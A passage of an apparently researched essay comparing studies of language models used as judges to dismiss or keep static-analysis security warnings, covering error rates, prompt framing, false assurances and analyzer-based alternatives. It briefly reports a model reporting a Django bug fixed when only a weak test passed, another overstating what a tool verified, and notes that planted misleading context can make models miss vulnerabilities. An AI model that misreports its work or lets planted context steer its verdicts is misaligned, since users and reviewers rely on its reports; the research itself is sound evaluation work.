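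The agents also made the opposite mistake on weak cryptography, which accounted for many of the false alarms they failed to remove, so leniency alone does not explain their errors on this weakness. In the cases Xiong and Zhang examined, the code printed error details to the web page. The agents counted this as support for the cryptography warning, though printing error details can be a flaw of a different kind.

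The type of weakness cannot be the whole explanation either, because *QASecClaw* kept nearly all the true warnings about hashing, cryptography and cookies. Semgrep missed 40 of the 129 programs with weak hashing, which may have been the harder cases. But even if Claude dismissed all 40, it must also have dismissed at least 69 of the 89 that Semgrep flagged.

The two systems used different models, prompts and tools, and no experiment has tested these differences one at a time. *QASecClaw* prompts its judge to reason specifically about the reported CWE type, which may have kept the judge focused on the right question. The judge's task was also easier in one respect, because every Semgrep warning about hashing, cryptography and cookies in that study was correct. A judge that kept all of these warnings would have made no mistakes on them.

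Both systems had trouble with trust boundary violations. *QASecClaw* dismissed all 26 false alarms of this type, but also 33 of the 68 true warnings, so more than half of its dismissals were wrong. (The paper's text gives 48 wrong dismissals, but that count includes 15 programs that Semgrep never flagged.) The paper's explanation is that the model may have applied a stricter definition than the benchmark does. Whether stored data counts as trusted can depend on the design of the whole application, so some of the 33 dismissals may reflect disagreement about the label.

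The overall loss of 3.1 percent also slightly understates how often *QASecClaw*'s model wrongly dismissed true warnings. The system keeps every warning in a batch when the model's answer fails to arrive or is unreadable, and this happened in 10 to 15 of about 122 batches. If those batches contained a typical mix of true and false warnings, the model dismissed about 3.5 percent of the true warnings it judged.

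### How much depends on the model

The choice of model made a large difference on warnings from real projects. Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on 79 vulnerable versions of open-source Java projects and drew a random sample of 50 from the 3,426 warnings it produced. They labeled 19 as true and 31 as false. Two labels came from matching warnings to known fixes, and the first author assigned the other 48 by hand.

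The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper. Each cell gives the true warnings dismissed, then the false alarms dismissed. Totals vary because some combinations have verdicts for fewer than 50 warnings.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | 5 of 19 / 19 of 31 | 11 of 19 / 21 of 31 | 8 of 14 / 24 of 28 |
| Aider | 4 of 19 / 23 of 30 | 2 of 19 / 17 of 31 | 8 of 14 / 25 of 27 |
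| OpenHands | 2 of 19 / 21 of 31 | 0 of 19 / 12 of 31 | 12 of 18 / 28 of 30 |
| SWE-agent | 5 of 19 / 18 of 28 | 2 of 19 / 15 of 29 | 9 of 19 / 25 of 28 |

GPT-5 in OpenHands dismissed 93 percent of the false alarms, the highest share in the study, but also about 12 of 18 true warnings. (The percentages would also fit 6 of 9, if it had answered only half the sample.) Its dismissals were weak evidence that a warning was false, because 30 percent of the warnings it dismissed were true, compared with 37.5 percent of all the warnings it answered.

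In the same framework, Claude dismissed only 2 of 19 true warnings and removed about two-thirds of the false alarms. DeepSeek dismissed no true warnings but left 19 of the 31 false alarms for a person to check.

Xiong and Zhang calculate F1 for this sample with false alarms as the thing to find, so judges that dismiss many warnings score high. GPT-5 in Aider has the highest score, 0.83, even though it dismissed 8 of the 14 true warnings it answered. DeepSeek in OpenHands, the only combination that kept every true warning, has the lowest, 0.56.

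With only 19 true warnings, the difference between dismissing two and dismissing five could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 dismissed so many more true warnings in OpenHands than the other two models did, though results from a single sample may not hold for other projects.

DeepSeek dismissed 11 true warnings when it worked from a single prompt, but no more than two in any framework. Xiong and Zhang's separate analysis of the OWASP results suggests one possible reason. They found 145 safe programs that DeepSeek had judged correctly on its own but wrongly called vulnerable in SWE-agent. Its reasoning had often drifted from the reported flaw to other concerns, such as error handling or missing cookie settings.

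This kind of drift could also lead a judge to keep a true warning for the wrong reason, but Xiong and Zhang did not check whether this happened with the 19 true warnings.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, but newer models still make these mistakes. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), filters running on GPT-5.5 missed 27.5 to 45.0 percent of confirmed bugs.

### What the judge can examine

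A judge may need to read other files before it can tell whether a warning is real. Xiong and Zhang tested this on 50 CodeQL warnings from five C and C++ projects, using code newer than Claude Sonnet 4's training data. Of these, 28 were true and 22 were false. Claude in SWE-agent dismissed one of the true warnings and kept one of the false ones.

This is much better than the same combination's results on the Java samples, but the warnings were also different. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms wrongly flagged a variable as unused. Those warnings don't concern security, and a judge can check them by searching the file for the variable's name.

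The researchers then removed the agent's abilities one at a time. Without access to other files, it lost 26 of its 48 correct verdicts, answering "unknown" in all 26 cases. The lack of context didn't lead this judge to dismiss true warnings because it could answer "unknown", an option BlueCodeAgent's final judge doesn't have.

When Xiong and Zhang put the files that the agent had opened into a single prompt, Claude dismissed only 8 of the 22 false alarms, the same number as without those files. The full agent dismissed 21, which the researchers attribute to gathering evidence step by step.

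The Tencent study by Du and colleagues shows that analysing a program's logic more accurately can reduce both kinds of error. The 105 real bugs in the study all involve missing memory references, out-of-range access or division by zero. Some of the same researchers developed LLM4PFA, the method that performed best. It uses conventional analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the reported fault, and a language-model agent then works out whether all of them can hold at once. If they cannot, the method dismisses the warning.

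The table compares this method with a basic prompt. The numbers of real bugs dismissed are calculated from the published recall.

| Model | Basic prompt: false alarms removed | Basic prompt: real bugs dismissed | LLM4PFA: false alarms removed | LLM4PFA: real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 36 | 98% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 18 | 94% | 13 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 52% | 40 | 98% | 22 |
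| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 17 | 95% | 15 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o dismissed 45 percent of the false alarms and 34 percent of the real bugs, which is only slightly better than dismissing warnings at random. With every model, LLM4PFA dismissed far more false alarms and fewer real bugs. It still dismissed 13 to 26 of the 105 real bugs, depending on the model, and the two models that dismissed the most false alarms also dismissed the most real bugs. Du and colleagues note that its recall of 75 to 88 percent falls short of the 90 percent that companies expect, so people still need to review some of the warnings.

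Long and complicated functions remained difficult. The functions that every method got wrong had, on average, 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than functions in the full dataset. These averages combine wrongly dismissed bugs with false alarms that the judges kept, so they don't show that long code makes a judge more likely to dismiss a true warning.

The dataset may also make the judges look better than they would be in daily use. Du and colleagues left out warnings that Tencent's reviewers could not settle, which were probably among the hardest. They also treated the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, so a judge would have received credit for dismissing a real bug that the reviewers had missed.

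### Pressure to reduce noise

A prompt written to filter out false alarms can also make a judge dismiss more true warnings. Xiong and Zhang tested two prompts on the 50 C and C++ warnings, using Claude Sonnet 4 without an agent framework. With their ordinary prompt, Claude dismissed 8 of the 22 false alarms and 1 of the 28 true warnings. With a prompt modeled on LLM4SA, the earlier filtering system, it dismissed 17 false alarms and 9 true warnings.

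The prompt probably caused the change, because the model and the warnings were the same, though a sample of 50 leaves some room for chance. The paper does not isolate which part of the prompt was responsible. It calls the result an improvement because F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.71.

Other research confirms that wording alone can shift a model's verdicts. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to look for vulnerabilities and changed only the text around the code. For example, they contrast an instruction to verify that code meets security standards, which may suggest a routine check, with an instruction to identify threats.

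Framing had the largest effect of the three influences tested. The average score was 33.2 percent on a measure of how far a model's verdicts differ between reassuring and alarming versions of the prompt. Changes in the surrounding text made the models more or less willing to flag code, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Verdicts on flaws that require reasoning about what the code means were generally 1.3 to 2 times as sensitive to these influences as verdicts on flaws with a recognizable pattern.

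It is reasonable to infer that a prompt stressing the need to cut false alarms would increase wrong dismissals, but that experiment did not test this, because its models examined code directly instead of ruling on a tool's warnings.

The way researchers measure success can also favor judges that dismiss more warnings. According to Deshapriya and colleagues, earlier studies evaluated their filters only by the percentage of false alarms removed. A team that chooses between versions of a judge on that basis will tend to pick the one that dismisses the most. The BlueCodeAgent paper doesn't say whether the goal of removing false alarms influenced how the team worded the final judge's prompt.

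### Judges with written guidance

None of these judges had a constitution, but some received written guidance with a similar purpose. Du and colleagues added a description of the reported bug type to their basic prompt. Claude Opus 4 then removed 60 percent of false alarms instead of 26 percent, and dismissed about 14 real bugs instead of 18. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-Coder also removed more false alarms and dismissed about as many real bugs as before. But GPT-4o dismissed about 48 real bugs instead of 36, so the same kind of guidance can help one model and make another dismiss more real bugs.

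*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives its judges more specific help. For each CWE type, the prompt contains a short guide to the dangerous operations and the usual protections against them. The prompt also includes CodeQL's step-by-step trace of how the input travels through the program.

On 58 warnings from seven real Java projects, GPT-5 had a recall of 0.914 and an F1 of 0.955. These scores imply that it dismissed at most three true warnings, far fewer than it dismissed in OpenHands in Xiong and Zhang's study. The guidance may be one reason, but the two studies also used different projects and different ways of labeling warnings. The same guidance did not make every model reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.910 on the OWASP Benchmark but only 0.372 on the real projects.

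Iranmanesh and colleagues report that guidance for specific weaknesses consistently gave better results than a generic prompt. Deshapriya and colleagues point out that in that study's detailed results, most models improved but some got worse. In their own experiments, they put established coding standards into the prompt and tested three models on four sets of warnings, most of which concerned code quality rather than security. The best model's F1 ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Part of that spread may come from differences in the share of false alarms, which ranged from 15 to 71 percent across the sets. Having models debate a warning, or taking the most common of several answers, usually did not help.

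In these studies, researchers can supply guidance written for the suspected flaw because the tool has already reported it. BlueCodeAgent writes its constitution before any warning exists, so its principles may concern a different weakness.

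## When the judge accepts a false statement that the code is safe

A judge can also miss a vulnerability because its evidence contains a false assurance, such as a note that the code includes a check it actually lacks. Liu and Gao found that such notes lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 to 19 percentage points in five of the eleven model configurations they tested. Notes that falsely described a working check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy. The models usually looked for a check when a note described it as missing, but they often accepted an assurance without verifying it.

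### The same function with different notes

The experiment used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. The main results come from 187 of these pairs, and Liu and Gao set aside the other 729 mostly to develop and test remedies. In total, the models audited functions 16,572 times.

The notes came from the same analysis program as in the checklist pilot, which lists what is and isn't guaranteed at each sensitive operation. Liu and Gao left the code unchanged and varied only the notes:

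| Notes shown to the model | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All true notes | 374 |
| Only true notes about operations near the repair | 189 |
| Only true notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances (vulnerable versions only) | 83 |
| False alarms (repaired versions only) | 97 |

One pair comes from GPAC, a program for handling video and other media. The vulnerable version contains a check like this, here in simplified form with line numbers:

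```c
11  if (pps_id > 255)
12      return -1;
13  entry = &table[pps_id];
```

The check rejects numbers that are too large but accepts negative ones, and C does not prevent a negative index from reaching memory outside the table. Launchpad's vulnerability record *CVE 2021 30022* describes a similar flaw in GPAC, where a negative `pps_id` passes the check and the program crashes. The repaired function also rejects negative values.

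The true note for line 13 and its false counterpart differ in one respect:

| Note | Content |
|---|---|
| True | `pps_id` is at most 255 here, but nothing rules out a negative value |
| False assurance | "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)" |

Line 12 contains only `return -1;`, so a model that checks the cited line can see that the assurance is wrong. Liu and Gao designed all the false notes so that reading the function was enough to refute them. To create a false alarm, they usually took a concern that had been true of the vulnerable version, attached it to the repaired one, and deleted any note that contradicted it.

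The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", although it did not cover other functions. The models may have trusted the analysis more than they would have if the prompt had mentioned possible errors. But the same description accompanied the false alarms, so it alone does not explain why the models treated the two kinds of note differently.

### What the notes did to the verdicts

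True notes barely helped deepseek-chat, which found 45 percent of the vulnerable functions without notes. Adding every true note raised its overall accuracy by 2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −3 to +7). Showing only the notes near the repair raised it by 6 points, which could still be chance, and notes about other operations made no difference. Liu and Gao suggest that relevant notes help mainly by pointing the model to the right operation.

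To measure the effect of false notes, they compared them with true notes about the same operations in the same functions. These are the results for the first four configurations:

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes / false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% / 64% | 67% / 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% / 90% | 37% / 55% |
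| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% / 83% | 29% / 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% / 87% | 31% / 39% |

False assurances caused deepseek-chat to miss ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and it found only one that it had missed with true notes. It wrongly judged eight of the ten clean and gave no verdict on the other two. The drop in detection looks larger for deepseek-v4-pro, but it was measured on 29 functions and is not statistically significant.

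False alarms about a missing check made deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash clear more repaired functions rather than fewer, and both increases were significant. A false alarm drew the model's attention to an operation, and the model found that the check was there. It then cleared the function more often than when a true note had simply listed the check.

Liu and Gao later tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max.

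These drops measure the effect of replacing a true note with a false one, not of adding a false assurance where there was no note. In the GPAC example, the true note warns about negative values, so replacing it removes a useful warning as well as adding a false statement. For deepseek-chat, true notes near the repair raised detection by about 6 points over no notes, which suggests that losing them could account for a sizable part of the 11-point drop. The false alarms similarly both removed true statements about a working check and added false ones.

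The models may also have differed less than the table suggests. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected by false assurances on the main set, but on 300 new pairs its detection rate fell from 89 to 78 percent. Deepseek-chat's rate fell by 6 points on those pairs, which was not significant. In an unplanned analysis of the combined sets, Liu and Gao found that false assurances lowered detection by 8 points for both models.

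### Measuring the asymmetry

Accuracy can hide how strongly a model responds to false notes. A model that already flags nearly every function has little room to move when it receives a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim, again compared with true notes about the same operations:

Δ(assurance) = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

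Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for repaired functions

*A* = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

P(safe | false assurance) is the share of functions that the model calls safe when it sees false assurances, and the other terms are defined the same way. A shift of +1 would mean that the false notes changed every verdict to match their claim, while a negative shift means that they moved verdicts away from it. The asymmetry *A* is positive when false assurances shift verdicts toward their claim more than false alarms do, and zero when the two shifts are equal.

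In the first four configurations, the average shifts were +0.03 for assurances and −0.10 for alarms, so *A* was +0.13. But Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing those results. Before running the seven later models, they wrote down a prediction, the list of models and the method of analysis.

The prediction held. The average shifts were +0.11 for assurances and −0.06 for alarms, and the mean asymmetry was +0.16 after rounding, with a 95 percent confidence interval from +0.10 to +0.24. The asymmetry was positive for six of the seven models, and for five of them the individual model's confidence interval excluded zero. Liu and Gao published the written prediction only after collecting the data, so outsiders have no proof of when they wrote it.

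Only kimi-k2.6 was unaffected by either kind of false note. However, it called 79 percent of functions vulnerable when given true notes and correctly cleared only 22 percent of the repaired ones. Because it flagged so many functions, it would be a poor filter for false alarms.

### Why an assurance can end the search

The models' written answers suggest a reason for the asymmetry. When a note said a check was missing, the models typically went to the cited operation, quoted the check and called the note a false positive. When a note said a check was present, they more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to other operations. Liu and Gao conclude that models search for a check when told it is missing but stop searching when told it is present.

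They counted how often an answer disputed a false note, using a program that looked for phrases such as a statement that the note was inaccurate:

| Model | False alarms disputed | False assurances disputed |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 80% | 28% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 75% | 39% |
| kimi-k3 | 61% | 24% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 49% | 14% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 26% | 7% |
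| kimi-k2.6 | 53% | 58% |
| qwen-plus | 36% | 45% |

The program missed about a quarter or more of the disputes, so the true rates are higher. Two language models also labeled a sample of 80 answers. From these labels, Liu and Gao estimate that the models that wrote the answers rejected 70 to 81 percent of false alarms and 43 to 50 percent of false assurances. One of the researchers labeled 20 of those answers and agreed with both labeling models on all of them.

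Qwen-plus was an exception, but its results still fit the explanation. It disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and when it disputed a false assurance, its verdict was correct in 35 of 37 cases. Its resistance on the main set may therefore have come both from checking the assurances and from its tendency to flag most functions.

Another possibility is that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. A model can disprove an alarm by finding one check that exists, but to disprove an assurance it has to establish that no adequate check exists. Liu and Gao tested this by giving deepseek-chat the notes in a separate call and asking it to confirm or refute each one against the code.

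| Type of note | Number of claims | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 251 | 76% |
| False alarm | 428 | 79% |
| True statement that a condition holds | 203 | 2% |
| True concern about something not guaranteed | 488 | 45% |

When asked directly, the model could refute most false assurances, almost as often as it could refute false alarms. This suggests that it accepted many false assurances during the audits because it did not check them. But they may also be somewhat harder to refute. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

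The model also refuted 45 percent of the true concerns (last row of the table). A system that discarded every refuted note could therefore lose correct warnings, much like the judges that wrongly dismissed true warnings from conventional tools.

People make similar mistakes with automated aids. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, this bias has led people to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to follow its incorrect advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed such errors to how people allocate their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

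Liu and Gao see a similar pattern in their models, which read the relevant lines correctly when they looked at them. The comparison does not establish the cause of this behavior. Training models to agree with users could also make them accept assurances, especially ones that reduce the remaining work. The security-focused prompt may also have made alarms stand out. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

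### Which remedies helped

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how each changed the detection of vulnerable functions when the notes contained false assurances. All rows except the last are for deepseek-chat.

| Change | Functions from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11 points, not significant |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Main set | 64% to 82% |
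| Remove all assurances | Main set | No effect |
| Print the source line that each note cites | Main set | No effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | New pairs | 38% to 45%, not significant |
| Check notes in a separate call and hide refuted ones | Development set | +6 points |
| Check notes in a separate call and show which ones were refuted | Development set | 59% to 72% |
| Have the model give a verdict before it sees the notes | Development set | +5 points |
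| Combine an early verdict with separate checking | Development set | +6 points |
| Check notes separately and show which ones were refuted | Final test set | 54% to 66% |
| The same method with qwen-plus | Final test set | 78% to 84%, not significant |

Liu and Gao replaced each statement that a condition holds with a reminder to verify what the tool had reported. This raised detection by 18 points on 83 functions, but on 66 functions from new pairs the gain fell to about 8 points and was no longer significant. Luck could have inflated the first result, because Liu and Gao had picked this rewording as the best of four changes using the same 83 functions.

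Even when the contradictory code was printed next to the note, the models did not use the contradiction unless the prompt asked them to check the claim. In the GPAC example, `return -1;` would appear beside the assurance that line 12 checks for negative values.

After the failed replication, Liu and Gao compared further methods on a separate development set and chose one to test once on 300 unseen pairs. In that method, a first call checks each note against the code, quotes the deciding line and marks the note as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The auditing call then receives the confirmed and unclear notes, with the unclear ones marked, and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

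In the final test, deepseek-chat found 23 vulnerable functions that it had previously missed under false assurances, but missed 6 that it had previously found. Its accuracy with true relevant notes did not change. The number of answers disputing a false assurance rose from 56 to 114 out of 141. The model still missed a third of the vulnerable functions, and the method requires twice as many calls.

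The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could be due to chance. When the notes were true, its detection of vulnerable functions fell by 5 points, which was also not significant. The final test therefore supports separate checking for one model, but whether separate checking helps others is uncertain.

Part of the benefit may also come from a hint that real evidence would not always supply. A refuted assurance identifies a missing check, which may lead the model to the flaw. In the final test, deepseek-chat found 66 percent of the vulnerable functions when a list showed the refuted assurances and about 60 percent when it had ordinary true notes. The hint could also explain why, on the development set, showing refuted notes worked better than hiding them.

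Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, argue for a stricter separation. They attribute many errors to models deciding too early that a safety requirement is met, and say better prompting cannot solve the problem. In their LeanGuard system, a language model interprets the code and a symbolic component decides whether a requirement holds. A further step weighs both verdicts, because failing to prove that code is safe does not show that it has a flaw. For flaws where a program frees the same memory twice (CWE-415), this raised recall from 0.21 to 0.41, but more than half still went undetected.

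### How far the result reaches

The eleven configurations came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All but two ran without extended reasoning. The functions in the main set had at most 150 lines, and the models audited each one without access to the rest of its project. Many results for individual models are based on only 60 to 90 functions.

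Liu and Gao also wrote the false notes themselves, so the experiment does not show how often real tools produce such errors. The notes were easy to refute, and Liu and Gao suggest that models might defer even more to errors that are harder to detect.

Real tools do give false reassurance, though it is usually less specific. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), people checked 1,080 samples of code written by language models and found 61 percent secure, while CodeQL classified 80 percent as secure. Even if CodeQL recognized every secure sample, almost a quarter of those it classified as secure must have been insecure.

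Someone could also plant misleading context on purpose, and Shahriar and colleagues show that this can make models overlook vulnerabilities.

### Is a passing test treated as an assurance?

Liu and Gao did not test how models respond to passing test output, since all their notes came from static analysis. But a passing test is also an assurance, and a judge might likewise treat the question as settled and stop looking for the flaw.

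The see_user_profile case shows how this could happen. The program printed "no vulnerabilities found", which was too broad. To discover this, a judge would have to compare the six tests with the access rules and notice that one situation had no test, just as it would have to notice that a check was missing from the code.

There are also reasons to expect a judge to respond differently to test output than to the experiment's false assurances. The test results were true, and only the general conclusion drawn from them was too broad. Running code also provides evidence that reading it does not, so a judge has good reason to give a relevant test some weight. Finally, BlueCodeAgent's last call receives the original warning together with the test output, whereas the notes in the experiment contained no competing warning about the flaw, because the false assurances had replaced the relevant concerns.

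The closest evidence about passing security checks comes from Shahriar and colleagues. In one part of their study, they told models that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". In another, they told models that the code had or had not passed the security checks developers run before merging a change. They compared vulnerability detection in C and C++ functions under these prompts with detection under a neutral prompt.

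Among five models that responded in the expected direction, "SAFE" lowered detection by an average of 11.1 percentage points and "passed" lowered it by 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate, for example, fell 12 points after "SAFE" and 2.3 points after "passed". A negative verdict changed detection by about 8 points in either wording. When the verdict was worded as a passed or failed check, a failure therefore influenced the models more than a pass, the reverse of Liu and Gao's asymmetry.

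Not every model followed this pattern. A passed check lowered detection by 9.4 points for Mistral Small 3, and neither a passed nor a failed check changed GPT-5.2's results much.

The type of claim may explain the difference between the two studies. A model can look for a particular check on a particular line, but it cannot use the code to verify that an unnamed security check passed. General labels mostly changed how willing models were to flag code, while specific claims also affected whether they examined it.

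BlueCodeAgent's test output has features of both. The test program contains specific cases that a judge can examine, while the printed sentence gives a general result. That sentence also says "no vulnerabilities found", which resembles the "SAFE" label more than a bare statement that the code passed would. It may therefore influence the judge more than the test results alone, but no experiment has compared the two with this judge.

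Research outside security shows that models often accept wrong results from tools that run code. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the output of a web search, a second language model and a code executor, then gave it to 14 models. On average, the models adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time for each tool, and 68 percent of the time for web search. The false output often replaced an answer the model had gotten right without the tool. In some cases, the model's reasoning included doubts about the result or even the correct answer.

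Those outputs were wrong, whereas a passing test is more likely to be correct but limited. A case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when AI agents should decline to act, is closer to the passing test. None of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, questioned a spatial impossibility in the evidence they were given. Gemini 3 Flash used a verification tool that does not check for such problems, then concluded that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment." One selected case cannot show how common this error is, but it shows that recent models can also treat a tool's approval as covering something the tool never checked.

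A more systematic test suggests that models do not always overstate a result. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, a different Gao (2026) had two models interpret records of software checks. All 122 usable judgments about the results were correct. Of the 128 responses, 16 misreported facts about the checks, and another 11 got the facts right but claimed more than the evidence allowed.

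Gao also gives an example from repairs to Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to make a command send any waiting output immediately. A model instead made the program send output whenever it wrote any, and the command still did nothing. The test passed because it checked only that output had been sent at some point, which was true. The model reported the problem as fixed, although the test had not shown that the command worked.

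## Choosing what may close a warning

Dismissing a warning means deciding that no input can trigger the flaw. BlueCodeAgent lets a model make that decision after reading test output. Other systems base it on a program analyzer's results, attacks that experts wrote in advance, or a search for a working attack. In an experiment that changed only whether an analyzer or a language model made the decision, the analyzer kept warnings about four real bugs and the model dismissed them.

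### Leaving the decision to an analyzer

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* describes EVIDENT, a later system from some of the people who built BugLens. EVIDENT's language model writes a small C program, called a harness, that sets up the part of the Linux kernel the warning concerns, but it never judges the warning itself. A conventional analyzer, Frama-C/Eva, then determines whether the reported error can occur in that program.

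Eva tracks the full range of values that each variable might hold, rather than running the code on sample inputs. When it rules out an error, it therefore does so for every input the harness allows. Eva needs a harness because analyzing the entire kernel this precisely would be impractical.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a real bug in an Android sound driver, shown here in simplified form:

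```c
/* value: a 64-bit number that the user controls */
if (value > 16)
    return -EINVAL;
int n = value;               /* keeps only the lowest 32 bits */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];     /* items has 16 entries */
```

The check appears to keep the loop inside the array, but it can let the loop write one entry past the end. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is less than 16, but its lowest 32 bits equal 17, which causes the extra write. EVIDENT rediscovered this bug after an earlier LLM filter and human reviewers had overlooked it.

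A model could hide the same bug by writing a harness in which `value` lies between 0 and 16, as it would in normal use. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, even though the kernel still has one. EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to start with the full range of their type, and it checks three things about each harness:

- The inputs still have their full range when execution enters the kernel code.
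- Eva reaches the operation that the warning is about.
- Eva does not skip a step on the reported path and then reach a later one.

If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness. EVIDENT closes a warning only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the error. Otherwise the warning stays open, including when the analysis runs out of time.

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, in which a model decides. They ran BugLens without its security impact assessment so that both systems answered the same question.

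| Model | EVIDENT: false alarms removed | EVIDENT: real bugs missed | BugLens: false alarms removed | BugLens: real bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 | 127 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 0 | 127 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 | 132 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 | 28 | 4 |

With every model, EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs and removed between 48.8 and 63.8 percent of the false alarms. The weaker models mostly differed in how often they failed to produce a usable harness. GPT-5.4 mini left 47 warnings unresolved, and GPT-5.5 left one.

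The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5 with access to the kernel source, removed 124 false alarms and missed 18 bugs. When the researchers told it to put avoiding missed bugs first, it still removed 123 false alarms and missed only 11 bugs, but those 11 were more than a quarter of all the bugs.

To test the decision rule itself, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the finished harnesses, Eva's results and the kernel source, and let it make the final ruling. It missed 4 of the 40 bugs and removed 98 false alarms, doing worse than Eva on both counts. In three of the misses, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers. In the fourth, it discounted Eva's alarm because it judged the operation safe.

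Control over the harness also affected how many bugs the system missed. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input ranges and no checks followed, the system removed 116 false alarms but missed nine bugs. Requiring full ranges, still without the checks, reduced the misses to one.

Zero misses in 40 bugs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9 percent. All but one of the bugs came from a single detector, Suture, and the researchers had debugged their three checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. The checks also don't prove that a harness preserves every route to a bug.

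EVIDENT had the lowest plain accuracy of the systems running GPT-5.5, at 71.0 percent against 73.0 to 76.5 for the others, because it left more false alarms open. In 22 of the 58 false alarms it left open, the code contained the necessary protection, but Eva was not precise enough to confirm it. In 21, the harness used simplified versions of other functions, which may have left out limits that the real functions impose.

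EVIDENT also requires a warning that identifies an untrusted input, a path through the code and an error that Eva can check for. The researchers evaluated it only on memory and integer errors. It would be little help with the employee function, where the question is who should be allowed to see a record.

### Attacks that experts wrote in advance

In SecCodeBench-V2, expert-written attack tests decide most verdicts. Code reaches them only after passing functional tests, and the model that wrote it gets up to three attempts to fix any failures in the functional tests.

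Chen and colleagues publish one case in full, a Go function that measures how quickly another computer responds. The flawed version puts the computer's name between single quotes and passes the result to a command shell. Eight attack tests each use a different special character or sequence to try to inject a second command, then check for a file that this command would have created.

Seven of those eight tests would pass on the flawed code. The shell treats everything between single quotes as plain text, so a semicolon or a pipe symbol does nothing there. Only the attack that contains a single quote can end the quoted text early and run its command. If a model had written only a semicolon test, the vulnerable code would have passed.

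The benchmark leaves only five or six of the 98 cases to its panel of LLM judges, depending on whether predictable random numbers count as weak cryptography. The cases left to the panel are all in Java.

The judges receive a narrow question written for the case. In the published example, they must call a configuration file unsafe if it contains the database username or password in plain text. This leaves them far less to work out than a general principle in a constitution would.

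Chen and colleagues report no comparison with human labels and no error rate for the panel. The panel's majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each miss a flaw 20 percent of the time, the majority misses it 10.4 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20 percent when they all miss the same flaws.

Lunghi and colleagues did check their judge, which rated programs on the RiskyPy benchmark, against the two engineers' labels. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74 percent of the 50 programs and with the other on 72 percent. The engineers agreed with each other on 33 programs (66 percent), and the judge gave the same label for 28 of those. These figures do not separate missed flaws from false alarms, but they give readers some idea of how far to trust the judge.

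### When a search finds no attack

Expert tests exist only for flaws that someone already knows about. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that uses a model to search for attacks on new code. FALCON reports a flaw only when it has a counterexample, which consists of a script that attacks the program, a record of what the program did, and the reason that this behavior is a violation.

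FALCON does not let the model that writes the attack scripts specify the correct result, because that expected result could repeat the code's own mistake. After each script runs, FALCON checks for a crash and then applies 21 fixed rules to the record of the run. If these checks are inconclusive, a second model reads the record without access to the code.

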